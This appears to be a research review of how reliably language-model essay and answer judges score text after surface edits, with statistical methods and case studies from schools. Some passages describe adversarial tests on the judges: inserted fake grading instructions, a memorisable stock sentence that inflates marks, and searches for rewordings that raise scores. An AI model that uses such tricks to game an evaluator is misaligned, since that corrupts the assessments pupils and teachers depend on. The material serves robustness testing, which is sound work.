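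Whether changes to layout or wording do more harm to scoring depends on how one counts errors. Averaged over the four judges, scores for paraphrased essays differed from the label by 0.95 points, compared with about 0.83 for both essays with white-space changes and identical copies, so paraphrasing did slightly more harm by this measure.

The harness also tested yes-or-no judgments of whether chatbot answers were harmful, with mixed results. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about national security and public safety, the judges matched the label for 72.5 to 82.5% of reformatted answers, 57.5% of paraphrases and 83% of identical copies. They did worse on paraphrases than on reformatted answers, the opposite of the paper's claim. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, they matched the label for 50 to 62% of reformatted answers, 72% of paraphrases and 68% of copies, which fits the claim, though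 again with few samples.

The paper's broader conclusion, that no judge was reliable everywhere, is better supported. In a test with altered records of AI agents at work, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 94% of the records edited to satisfy the rubric but only 69% of those edited to violate it. Llama 4 Maverick, by far the cheapest judge, often did as well as the expensive ones. The harness already sends each judge identical copies, so it could also test invariance properly by comparing a judge's scores for the edited essays with that judge's repeated scores for the originals.

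### Replacing the judge

A noise floor measured for one judge applies only to that judge, and a newer model will not necessarily behave the same way or do better. Yang, Hou and Yang compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and four successive releases of the MiniMax model, using the same texts and instructions. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised Qwen3's accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%, but further increases in size brought smaller and less regular gains. No MiniMax release differed significantly from the one before it on any of the three datasets in which judges compared two answers. The newest release, M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed.

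Two releases of a model can be similarly accurate but make different mistakes. One might give higher scores to formal wording and the other to long paragraphs. If a school replaces its essay judge, it needs to remeasure the noise floor and repeat the surface-edit tests.

The model can also change without the tester choosing a new one. Norman and colleagues warn that providers update hosted models, sometimes without notice, and describe their own figures as a five-week snapshot. In *JudgeSense*, the agent harness matched the names "Sonnet" and "Opus" to later models than the ones the researchers had tested directly. If a paper gives only a product name, it may therefore be impossible to run the same judge again.

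### What to fix and publish before testing an edit

Before grading any edited text, the tester should fix and publish:

- the exact model version, the provider, the dates of the test and any software between the tester and the model;
- the temperature, the reasoning setting and the limit on the length of replies;
- the complete instructions and rubric, with the score levels and criteria in the order the judge receives them;
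- the rule for extracting a verdict, including what happens to refusals and unreadable replies;
- the number of repeats, and how large a change will count as a failure.

The repeats should use the same settings as the judge's intended use. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three repeats at a temperature of 0, but if a school's essay judge runs at 1, a noise floor measured at 0 will be too low. They also switched off reasoning in the models that normally reason before answering, so their figures may not apply when reasoning is on. Caching should be off during repeats, because a cache returns a stored answer and makes the judge look perfectly consistent.

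The results should include every raw reply and score, because averages don't show which texts the judge scores inconsistently. They should also include the number of replies the program could not read. In *JudgeSense*, 22% of Claude Sonnet's replies on the relevance task did not fit the required format, and the provider flagged another 25% as refusals, so Sonnet's agreement on that task was low partly because it often gave no usable answer.

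The tester should grade originals and edited versions in a mixed order over the same period. If the tester grades all the originals first and the provider updates the model halfway through, any change in scores caused by the update will look like an effect of the edit. Grading some of the originals again at the end can help detect such an update.

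## Calculating whether an edit moved the score

Suppose a judge scores 100 essays on a scale of 1 to 6, scores the same essays again, and then scores a paraphrase of each one. The table compares the later scores with the first ones. The numbers are invented, and every score that changes does so by one point.

| | Rose | Fell | Stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, graded again | 11 | 11 | 78 |
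| Paraphrase | 21 | 9 | 70 |

Paraphrasing changed 30 scores, but regrading alone changed 22, so most of the 30 changes could be noise. Their direction is harder to explain as noise, because regrading raised and lowered scores equally often, while paraphrasing raised more than twice as many as it lowered.

### The average shift

For each essay, the tester subtracts the original's score from the paraphrase's. This gives 21 differences of +1, nine of −1 and 70 of 0, so the average shift is

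(21 − 9) ÷ 100 = 0.12 points.

The standard deviation shows how much the differences vary from essay to essay. The squared differences add up to 30, so

s = √[(30 − 100 × 0.12²) ÷ 99] = 0.54.

Dividing this by √100 gives a standard error of 0.054, which is roughly how far the average would stray from the true shift in a typical sample of 100 such essays. The 95% confidence interval is

0.12 ± 1.98 × 0.054 = 0.01 to 0.23.

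The interval excludes zero, and the p-value is 0.03, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the rise.

The same calculation for the regraded essays gives an average shift of 0, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.09. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this kind of check a null test, in which two samples from the same unchanged model should show no difference. If regrading had also raised the scores, perhaps because the provider had updated the model, the tester could not have attributed the 0.12 increase to the paraphrases.

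The calculation works with only 100 essays because it compares each essay with its own paraphrase. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 across the essays. If the tester had instead compared 100 originals with paraphrases of 100 different essays, the standard error would have been

√(1.2² ÷ 100 + 1.2² ÷ 100) = 0.17,

about three times as large, and the 95% interval would have run from −0.21 to 0.45. Matching the precision of the paired test would take about ten times as many essays. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired differences for the same reason when two models answer the same questions.

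Several paraphrases of one essay don't count as several essays. If the tester makes five paraphrases of each of 100 essays, the 500 score differences are not independent, because an essay that gains from one paraphrase will probably gain from another. The simplest solution is to average the five differences for each essay and analyze the 100 averages. Treating related results as independent can make the standard error much too small. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if every question were independent.

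### Testing whether the shift is small enough

If the 95% interval had included zero, the tester could not have concluded that the judge was invariant. Suppose the test had used only 20 essays, of which four rose by a point and two fell by a point. The average shift would be 0.10, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.36. That shift would not be statistically significant, but the data would be compatible with a rise of a third of a point. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls reading such a result as "no difference" one of the most widespread mistakes in the scientific literature. A non-significant result can mean that the effect is negligible, or that the test was too small or too noisy to find it.

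An equivalence test can tell these apart. Before collecting any scores, the tester chooses a margin, here 0.25 points, and then tries to reject two hypotheses: that the true shift is +0.25 or more, and that it is −0.25 or less. For the 100 essays, the test statistics are

(0.12 − 0.25) ÷ 0.054 = −2.4

(0.12 + 0.25) ÷ 0.054 = 6.9.

To reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, the upper statistic must be below −1.66 and the lower one above 1.66. Both statistics meet these thresholds, so the data rule out a shift as large as the margin in either direction. This procedure is called two one-sided tests (TOST).

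A 90% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. It runs from 0.03 to 0.21, inside the range from −0.25 to 0.25. The confidence level is 90% because each one-sided test allows a 5% chance of error.

The shift in the example is therefore distinguishable from zero and also within the margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out the four results that are possible when a tester checks for both a difference and equivalence:

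| | 95% interval excludes zero | 95% interval includes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval inside the margin | There is a shift, but it is acceptably small | No shift is detectable, and the data rule out a large one |
| 90% interval crosses the margin | There is a shift, and it may be too large | The test is inconclusive |

The test with 20 essays is inconclusive, because its 90% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.31.

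The result depends on the margin, and the judge in the example would fail with a margin of 0.15. Tomek and colleagues recommend basing the margin on the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and stating the reason for it. *GENIE* (2026), which tests whether measures of novelty survive paraphrasing, sets it at 0.2 standard deviations of the original scores, or 0.24 points here. Economists rated papers 0.2 standard deviations higher after hours of professional editing, so this margin is generous for a paraphrase.

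The margin can differ for rises and falls in the score. If an edit might deserve a slightly higher score for clarity but never a lower one, the tester could allow a rise of 0.25 and a fall of only 0.10.

If the margin is too wide, almost any two sets of scores will pass as equivalent. With the half-point margin that Li and colleagues used for damaged research papers, soundness scores counted as equivalent before and after technical details were removed, even though removing them should have lowered the scores.

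Equivalence tests can also check whether the edits left quality roughly unchanged. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three annotators compared the quality of the two texts in each of 250 pairs on a five-point scale, with 3 meaning equal. None of the averages differed significantly from 3. That doesn't prove the texts were equal in quality, so the paper also used an equivalence test to show that every average was within 0.30 of 3.

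### Comparing flip rates

The flip rate was 30% after paraphrasing and 22% on regrading. To compare them, the tester needs to know which essays changed:

| | Changed after paraphrase | Unchanged after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Changed on regrading | 12 | 10 |
| Unchanged on regrading | 18 | 60 |

The 12 essays that changed both times may simply have had an unusual first score. They add the same amount to both flip rates, so the excess of eight comes entirely from the 18 essays that changed only after paraphrasing and the ten that changed only on regrading. If paraphrasing caused no extra flips, these 28 essays should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how uneven the split is:

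(18 − 10)² ÷ (18 + 10) = 2.29.

This gives a p-value of about 0.13, or 0.18 by an exact calculation that treats each essay as a coin toss. The excess is not significant by either method. But its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 18 percentage points, so paraphrasing could still be causing many extra flips.

The average shift was significant even though the excess of flips was not, because a flip rate ignores direction. 21 rises and 9 falls give the same flip rate as 15 of each. A tester who wants to know whether paraphrasing raises scores should test the average shift.

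### When shifts cancel

The average has the opposite weakness, because increases and decreases can cancel out. Suppose paraphrasing had raised 25 scores by a point and lowered another 25 by a point. The average shift would be 0, with a 90% interval from −0.12 to 0.12, and the judge would pass the equivalence test even though half the pupils would have received a different mark. This could happen if the judge gave higher scores to plain wording and the paraphraser simplified the ornate essays but made the plain ones wordier.

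Kaplan met this problem when testing whether further training had changed models' behaviour. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of them shifted clearly. Similarly, Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that when a judge is checked against human labels, its accuracy stays the same if it corrects some verdicts but gets an equal number wrong that it previously got right.

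Comparing the variance of the score differences can reveal shifts that cancel out in the average. In the main example, the variance is 0.288 after paraphrasing and 0.222 on regrading. If the judge is equally noisy on originals and paraphrases, the extra 0.066 comes from paraphrasing helping some essays more than others. The true shifts would then average 0.12 points with a standard deviation of 0.26 (the square root of 0.066), so paraphrasing would probably lower the marks of some essays. With 100 essays this estimate is very rough, and the real variation could be zero.

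It also helps to calculate the shift separately for groups of essays chosen in advance, such as long and short essays, or essays by native and second-language writers. An overall average near zero could hide a gain for one group and a loss for the other.

### Expressing the size of the shift

Researchers often report a shift as Cohen's d, which divides it by a standard deviation. For paired scores there are two common versions, and in the example they differ by a factor of two:

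shift ÷ standard deviation of the differences = 0.12 ÷ 0.54 = 0.22

shift ÷ standard deviation of the scores = 0.12 ÷ 1.2 = 0.10.

*A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* describes d_z, the version that uses the differences, as a signal-to-noise measure. d_z helps in working out how many essays to test, but it depends on how the tester runs the test. If the judge graded every text four times and the tester averaged the scores, the noise would shrink and d_z would rise from 0.22 to 0.34, although the average essay would still gain only 0.12 points.

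Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores makes Cohen's d smaller when the essays vary more in quality. Walsh and Ivan report "paired Cohen's d", which a reader could take to mean d_z, but their numbers fit the version that uses the scores' standard deviation. Adding a second copy of an answer lowered its average score by 0.29 points. Dividing that by the standard deviation of about 1.15 gives 0.25, close to the reported 0.24. Walsh and Ivan picked answers from across the whole range of scores, which probably made the standard deviation larger and d smaller than in an ordinary class.

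A more meaningful unit is the judge's own response to a real difference in quality. The tester takes essays that several careful readers place one rubric level apart and finds how far apart the judge scores them. If the gap is 0.8 points, paraphrasing is worth

0.12 ÷ 0.8 = 0.15 of a level.

Another judge might give nearly every essay a 3 or a 4, so that essays one level apart differ by only 0.3 points on average. The same 0.12-point change would then equal 0.4 of a level, even though it looks equally small on the rubric's scale. The human readers need to agree on the levels, because random errors in their marks would shrink the measured gap between levels and make the edit's effect look larger than it is.

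Another option is to divide the edit's effect by the drop a planted flaw causes, but a very serious flaw makes every surface edit look harmless. When Walsh and Ivan paired answers with questions about a different skill, the average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69. Adding the stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average by 0.17, or 12% of that drop. Hardly any real answers are as bad as one written for another question, so the 12% makes the sentence's effect look smaller than a comparison with a more typical flaw would.

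### How many essays and repeats to use

Miller gives a formula for the number of essays needed to detect a true shift of δ points with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level. If the judge grades each original and each paraphrase K times, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + 2σ² ÷ K) ÷ δ².

Here ω² is the variance of the true shifts between essays, estimated above as 0.066. The judge's noise on a single grading has variance σ², which is half the regrading variance, or 0.111, because the difference between two gradings contains the noise twice. To detect a shift of 0.12, the tester needs:

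| Gradings of each version | Essays | Total gradings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158 | 316 |
| 2 | 97 | 388 |
| 4 | 67 | 536 |

Repeat gradings reduce the number of essays needed but increase the total number of gradings. They are worthwhile if people have to check every paraphrase by hand, because the checking then takes more effort than the grading. The tester needs at least 37 essays however many repeats they use, because repeats don't reduce the differences between essays. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many essays.

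By this calculation, the test with 100 essays had only about a 60% chance of detecting a shift of 0.12. Larger studies can also lack the power to detect small effects. In 36 of the 87 combinations of judge and task that Bellibatlu and colleagues analysed, the estimated effect of rewording the instructions was smaller than the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. They call those results uninformative and do not count them as evidence of stability.

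Showing equivalence requires a separate calculation. If paraphrasing has no effect, about 40 essays give an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a margin of 0.25, but a margin of 0.10 requires about 250 essays. If the true shift is 0.12, showing that it is below 0.25 takes just over 100 essays.

Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor substitute for repeats, unless the judge will run that way in practice. Suppose a paraphrase raises the chance that the judge gives a 5 instead of a 4 from 45% to 55%. The average score rises by 0.1, but at temperature 0 the judge always gives the likelier score, so the score rises by a whole point. If the chance rises from 10% to 40%, the average rises by 0.3, but the score at temperature 0 stays at 4. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, and suggests using the model's probabilities directly where the provider reveals them.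 For example, if a judge gives a 4 with 60% probability and a 5 with 40%, its average score can be calculated as 4.4 without repeats.

Testing more essays also can't show whether the result holds for other judges. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calculated the uncertainty in average ratings, counting the choice of judge model and instructions as a source of error. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small. The problem may be milder here because comparing each essay with its paraphrase cancels out a judge's general strictness, but another judge could still react differently to the same paraphrases.

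### Why the best of several versions looks too good

Suppose a pupil writes five equally good versions of an essay and keeps the one with the highest score. If the noise in the judge's scores is roughly bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.5, chance alone will put the highest of the five scores about 0.58 points above the true level on average.

| Versions graded | Average inflation of the highest score |
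|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.93 |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated. The effect also applies to any search for rewordings that raise an AI reviewer's score.

The effect persists when some versions really are better. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much of the winner's lead is real. Let s be the standard deviation of the versions' true quality and e that of the noise. On average, the real share of the winner's lead over the group average is

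s² ÷ (s² + e²).

If s is 0.25 and e is 0.5, the share is 0.2. The highest-scoring of five versions will be about 0.65 points above the group average but will really be only 0.13 points better.

Choosing answers by score can therefore improve them little. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a judge score four answers to each of 5,000 requests. Picking the highest-scoring answer gained only 21% as much over a random pick as always picking the best answer would have. Tied scores were part of the problem. In a test with two answers per request, having the judge compare them directly raised this figure from 21% to 61%.

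Testers can fool themselves in the same way by trying many edits and reporting the one with the biggest effect. If the paraphrase in the example had been the most significant of four edits, its p-value of 0.03 would no longer be convincing. Holm's correction compares the smallest of four p-values with 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125, the next with 0.05 ÷ 3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such a correction to every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out.

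To find out how much better a winning version is, the tester should have the judge grade it and the original again, and use only the new scores. One new grading of each is not enough. If repeated gradings of the same version have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two averages of four gradings has a standard error of 0.35 points, and using 16 gradings of each version reduces it only to 0.18.

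If the tester chose an editing method because it worked best on one set of essays, its effect must be measured on different essays. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of tasks. With 16 tasks, the final instructions did 13 to 20 percentage points better on those tasks than on new ones. With 256 tasks, the gap was one to five points. Measuring the improvement on 64 new tasks removed the bias on average, but individual estimates were still off by about six points.

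## Results for student essays

Some scoring systems hardly react to surface edits of a student's answer, while others take off more than one point in ten for informal English. The most detailed evidence of a system that hardly reacts comes from Walsh and Ivan, who both work for Acuity Insights. The system marks a test of teamwork and similar skills that the company runs.

### A scorer built to ignore prose

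A GPT-5-series model picks out features of an answer, such as a way of resolving conflict when the question is about collaboration, and the system's formula turns them into a mark. The company developed the system with 26,571 answers that trained people had marked, and the system's marks were about as accurate as theirs.

Walsh and Ivan used 545 answers by 318 students, covering all 30 questions and the whole range of scores. They edited each answer in several ways and compared the new scores with the original ones. The table shows the main results, with Cohen's d based on the spread of scores across answers.

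| Edit | Average score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Add a second copy of the answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Add a summary of the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Reword at the lowest reading level (grade 3.2) | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Reword at the highest reading level (grade 13.2) | 3.22 | 0.10 |
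| Alter 10% of characters | 3.21 | 0.09 |
| Alter 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Alter 35% of characters | 2.80 | −0.25 |
| Alter 40% of characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Pair the answer with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Pair the answer with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Extra length alone did not raise scores. Summarising the scenario made the answers 77% longer on average, and the 95% interval for the effect on scores runs from −0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations. This is well within *GENIE*'s margin of 0.2, so the result is evidence of invariance and not just a failure to find an effect. The second copy, the stock sentence and the simplest rewording don't pass this test, because their intervals extend beyond 0.2.

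Walsh and Ivan think the second copy lowered scores because it made the answers less clear. They class organisation as irrelevant to this test, so the drop is a fault by their own definition, though lack of clarity would be a good reason to lower a mark for writing. The fault is at least harmless in practice, since it gives students no reason to repeat themselves.

The stock sentence seems to have helped weak answers most. If it had added 0.17 points to every answer, the standard deviation of the scores would have stayed at 1.17, but it fell to 1.02. A straight-line estimate from those figures is that an answer that scored 1.5 gained about 0.4 points and one that scored 4.5 gained nothing. Some of that gain may be fair credit for a relevant point, but a student can memorise the sentence before the test. Walsh and Ivan tried only one such phrase.

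Misspellings had little effect on the system's scores until they were very frequent. With 30% of characters altered, about five in every six five-letter words contain an error, yet the average score fell by only 0.13. The drop became noticeable at 35% and severe at 40%. At 50%, when the answers were close to random strings, the average score was 1.70, about the same as for an answer to the wrong question. Walsh and Ivan point out that human raters in earlier research gave quite different scores to texts with and without spelling errors, so an automated scorer may be fairer than people in this respect.

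In the table, altering 10% of the characters raised the average score by 0.10, and the interval excludes zero, even though random errors cannot improve an answer. The experiment tested ten error rates, so one such result could easily be chance. Walsh and Ivan give no scores for unedited answers graded a second time, so it is hard to tell whether other shifts of about 0.1 come from the edits or from variation in grading.

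The reading-level results are more consistent, with scores rising almost steadily from 2.89 for the simplest rewordings to 3.22 for the most complex. Lost content in the shortest versions cannot explain all of this increase, because the rewordings at grades 4.7 and 13.2 had almost the same average length, 47 and 49 words, and the grade 13.2 versions scored 0.22 points higher. GPT-5 mini wrote both sets, so a preference for its style is unlikely to explain the gap. The system may slightly favour complex prose, though the effect is small for a difference of more than eight school grades.

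The system gave the minimum score of 1.0 to 35% of answers paired with a question about a different skill, compared with 3.7% of correctly paired answers, so it doesn't simply give every answer a similar mark. It was more lenient when the mismatched question tested the same skill as the original. A good memorised answer about collaboration might therefore earn a passable mark on a collaboration question that it doesn't address.

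All these results concern one system. The company designed it to ignore the quality of the prose, and the company's own employees tested it. The answers averaged only 54 words. The results are good evidence that developers can build a scorer that ignores length and spelling, but weak evidence about how a general chatbot would mark a three-page essay.

### Repeated text and swapped words

Walsh and Ivan tried duplicating answers because Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, had found that duplication raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale. In the Acuity system, duplication lowered scores by 0.29 points.

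Ravindran and Choi tested a transformer-based scorer. Transformers are the type of neural network behind large language models, but developers of essay scorers usually train a smaller one to predict human marks directly from the text. If longer essays in the training data tend to have higher marks, the network can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. The Acuity system is less able to do this because its formula uses a list of features, and repeating an answer adds no new ones.

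This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments used different texts, rubrics and scales as well as different scorers. A repeated 54-word answer may also be easier to spot than a repeated essay. Running both systems on the same duplicated texts would show how much of the difference in results comes from the systems' design.

Rewording has also produced mixed results. In the study by Deng and colleagues, synonym swaps did the most harm to the marking of science answers, but paraphrases had almost no effect or slightly improved accuracy. The swaps more likely did harm because bad synonyms damaged the answers than because the judge reacted to unfamiliar wording. A paraphrase usually changes more of the wording than a few synonym swaps do, so if unfamiliar wording were the cause, paraphrases should have done at least as much harm.

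The reassuring result for paraphrases is also limited, because Deng and colleagues, as in the RAND harness, compared the judge's verdicts with labels rather than with its verdicts on the original answers. The judge was generally more lenient than the human markers, so an edit that made it harsher could have improved its accuracy.

In the same study, the researchers replaced students' answers with text that contained no science: a word such as "solution", a claim that the answer was good, or fake grading instructions. The judge rejected more than 90% of these replacements. In some of the cases where it accepted one, it seems to have given the student credit for reasoning that appeared only in the reference answer it had been given.

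### Informal and second-language English

The largest penalties come from an experiment with complete changes of style. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 20 essay prompts, 20 mathematics problems and 20 programming tasks. They then made three versions of each answer, one with grammar and spelling errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal mathematics answer began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked every answer from 1 to 10 under explicit instructions not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or non-standard English.

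On the essays, the models took off these average amounts anyway:

| Version of the essay | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

All six penalties were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, the only significant penalty was Qwen's 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics.

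Jadhav and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 4.25 for Llama's penalty for informal essays, far larger than the values for the Acuity system. Their p-values fit d_z, which divides the average penalty by its standard deviation across essays. It is so high here because the penalty hardly varied from essay to essay, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 points. The average penalty of 1.90 points is a better guide to what a student would lose, and that is still a serious loss.

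The main doubt is whether the edited essays were still as good as the originals. Informal language can make an argument vaguer. A careful marker might deduct marks from a pupil's essay on closing the high street for saying "loads of shops did way better" instead of "most shops took more money than usual". This is less of a concern for the grammar errors, which had the smallest penalties. The sample is also small, the researchers wrote the essays themselves, and both models are now old. Still, the results show that a model told to ignore style when judging essays may not do so.

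*Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (2026) tested second-language English in science answers. It paired answers in Standard American English with versions that kept the same science but left out articles, changed tenses and word order, and used prepositions as a speaker of another language might. Across three small graders, only two pairs got different verdicts. In both, the grader accepted the standard version of a correct answer and rejected the second-language version.

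Two cases are too few to establish a direction, since two would match half the time by chance. The probabilities behind the verdicts are more informative. The grader Qwen2.5-7B gave the second-language version a lower probability of being correct on 95% of the items, by an average of 0.055. Most answers were far enough from the pass mark that this did not change the verdict, so the flip rate alone suggests almost no problem, but a student with a borderline answer could fail because of it.

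Comparing marks for real students from different language groups is a poor substitute for such rewrites. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes an earlier study of 880 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. A version of GPT-3.5 trained on similar essays agreed less with human marks for Chinese speakers than for other groups. But the Chinese speakers had also written more of the weak essays, so the study could not separate the effect of first language from the effect of the essay's level.

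Counting errors in unedited essays has a similar problem. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) found that scores from ChatGPT and Llama fell as the number of language mistakes rose. One human rater's scores had a slight positive correlation with the number of mistakes, between 0.02 and 0.14. That rater probably wasn't rewarding mistakes, because longer essays contain more of them and also tend to get higher marks, which could hide a penalty.

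The evidence on dialect comes mostly from outside schools. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found biases against African American Language in reward models. Some of its comparisons used the same text translated between dialects, which can isolate the effect of dialect. The others cannot, because they used different texts that software had sorted by likely dialect.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets for traits such as calmness. Even when shown each tweet alone, one model gave a 4 for calmness to tweets in Standard American English 912 more times than to tweets in African American Vernacular English. Showing the two dialects together made the bias worse. Rating a tweet's calmness is very different from marking an essay, but the result is a reason to test for dialect bias in any marking system that compares essays.

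### Marking by comparison

No More Marking, a company that works with schools, already uses language models to assess essays by comparative judgement. As its *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* explains, a judge in this method chooses the better of two essays instead of matching each essay to a level in a rubric. A statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. The company had tried asking language models for marks directly, and its *Can you find the AI howler?* gives gross errors as a reason for changing to comparisons.

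By April 2026 the company had been using AI judges for about a year. Christodoulou, its director of education, and Wheadon, its chief executive, reported in *The black box of AI assessment* that the AI judges agreed with human judges on 82 to 83% of comparisons of creative writing, while two human judges agreed with each other on about 85%. When Christodoulou reviewed the largest disagreements, most seemed to come from human mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. She also tried to think of ways to get an undeserved top mark, but couldn't find one that would work.

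Human and model judgments agree well, but both may favor polished writing. Christodoulou and Wheadon acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that an AI could be perfectly reliable while measuring only length. They had planned adversarial tests but had not yet run them.

Studies of student essays report that AI judges agree with each other more than human judges do, which could mean only that the models have the same habits. Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, had three models from different companies mark 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in a second language. The models agreed with each other much more than they agreed with the human assessors.

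No More Marking has people make 10% of the judgments, so that two human judgments cover every piece of writing. This helps to catch gross errors but would do little to correct a small, consistent bias. In the standard model for comparisons, an essay at position a on the scale beats one at position b with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a)).

Suppose polishing an essay makes the AI judges choose it over an equally good one 60% of the time, while human judges choose each equally often. If AI makes all the judgments, the polished essay gains ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41 units on the scale. If 10% of the judgments are human, it wins 59% of the time and still gains 0.36 units. Two human judgments per essay are also far too few to detect the bias in any one case. The company could detect it by adding polished copies of some essays to the pool and comparing their positions on the scale with those of the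 originals.

### Feedback tools in German schools

In *Automatisierte Korrektur mit KI?*, Mühlhoff and Quägwer (2026) of Osnabrück University tested two products made for German schools, both based on large language models. FelloFish comments on a pupil's draft and then rates the final version, while Edaira suggests marks to teachers. The researchers used ten texts about lowering the voting age to 14, most of them imitations of pupils' work.

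The researchers first had each tool grade every text ten times. For the texts written by people, the gap between the highest and lowest overall rating averaged 12 percentage points with FelloFish and 19 with Edaira. The largest gaps were 24 and 35 points. Quägwer told Menhard that many of the ratings varied by more than a whole school grade (*Lerne schreiben wie ein Chatbot*, 2026).

FelloFish's comments often include example sentences that a pupil could use, so the researchers then tested whether it scores its own wording higher. For nine of the texts, they made one version that copied the suggested sentences as closely as possible and another that made the same points in different words. The copied versions scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average, and none scored lower than its paraphrase. A third set of versions, improved in ways the comments had not suggested, scored another 6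 points lower.

After criticism from FelloFish's founder and others, Mühlhoff conceded in *Rebuttal zu unseren Studien über KI-Korrektur- und Feedbacktools für den Schulunterricht* (September 2026) that this test had two weaknesses. No independent readers had checked that the copied and paraphrased versions were equally good, and the tool had graded each version only once.

The second weakness is probably less serious. A 12-point range across ten gradings suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. The difference between two single gradings would then have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, and the average of nine such differences would have a standard error of about 1.8. The 7.6-point gap is about four times that, so random variation is unlikely to explain it.

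The first weakness remains, because the tool's example sentences may have been clearer or more complete than the researchers' paraphrases. FelloFish also uses the earlier draft when it rates the final version, so it might have given pupils higher ratings for following its advice, which is easier to recognise when they copy it. Mühlhoff now calls the result a serious indication of a bias, but not proof of one.

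FelloFish's use of earlier drafts also led it to rate identical texts differently, an inconsistency that can be detected without judging their quality. When the researchers resubmitted an unchanged final version as a new pupil's first draft, its rating usually fell. The rating then rose with the next final version and fell again on resubmission. Part of the progress that a pupil sees after revising may therefore come from the text being labelled a revision. The researchers tested FelloFish in March 2025, and the company has since changed how pupils revise their work, so the current version may behave differently.

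Both tools gave their highest average rating to the one text written by ChatGPT. FelloFish's average for it was only one point above that of the best human text, 79% to 78%, and Mühlhoff accepts that a single text cannot show a general preference for AI writing. ETS researchers ran a larger comparison of AI-written and human GRE essays. According to Mühlhoff, e-rater scored the AI essays higher than human raters did, and polished language could hide weaker arguments.

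Edaira was also unreliable on texts that did not do the task. It gave 92.7% to one that described how to build a good argument but never made one. The researchers ran this test once, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. FelloFish did not make this error. It also gave 0% all ten times to an off-topic text about a visit to a swimming pool, while Edaira's ratings of that text ranged from 6% to 19%.

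Fobizz, whose marking tool Mühlhoff had tested in 2024, stopped offering it by default in August 2026. Mühlhoff quotes the company's explanation that language models rate the same text differently under the same criteria, and that a year and a half of development had not fundamentally changed this.

### Why the results differ

Some of the variation comes from differences in what the scores are meant to measure. Edaira gave the swimming-pool text no points for content. The text's marks all came from a separate language score, which makes up about a fifth of the total. A teacher may not want to reward good German in an off-topic essay, but the rating follows from the rubric.

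The rubric can matter as much when people mark the essays. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed scores that three Korean language and literature students gave to 24 AI-written essays and six student essays. The AI essays scored 18.35 points higher out of 100, and 44.7% of that gap came from spelling conventions and suitable register. All three raters gave every AI essay full marks for spelling. A judge that followed this rubric exactly would give a student essay a higher score if a chatbot had corrected its spelling.

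The type of task matters even when the judge and the instructions stay the same. In Jadhav and colleagues' study, the same two models penalised informal essays heavily but hardly penalised informal mathematics. A judge can check whether x equals 4, but an argumentative essay has no such answer, so an instruction to mark only its "content correctness" is open to interpretation. The Acuity system avoids some of this vagueness by looking for specific behaviour. Nobody has yet shown that this is why it is robust, but a simple test would be to have the same model mark the informal essays twice, once with a single overall score and once by checking a list of features.

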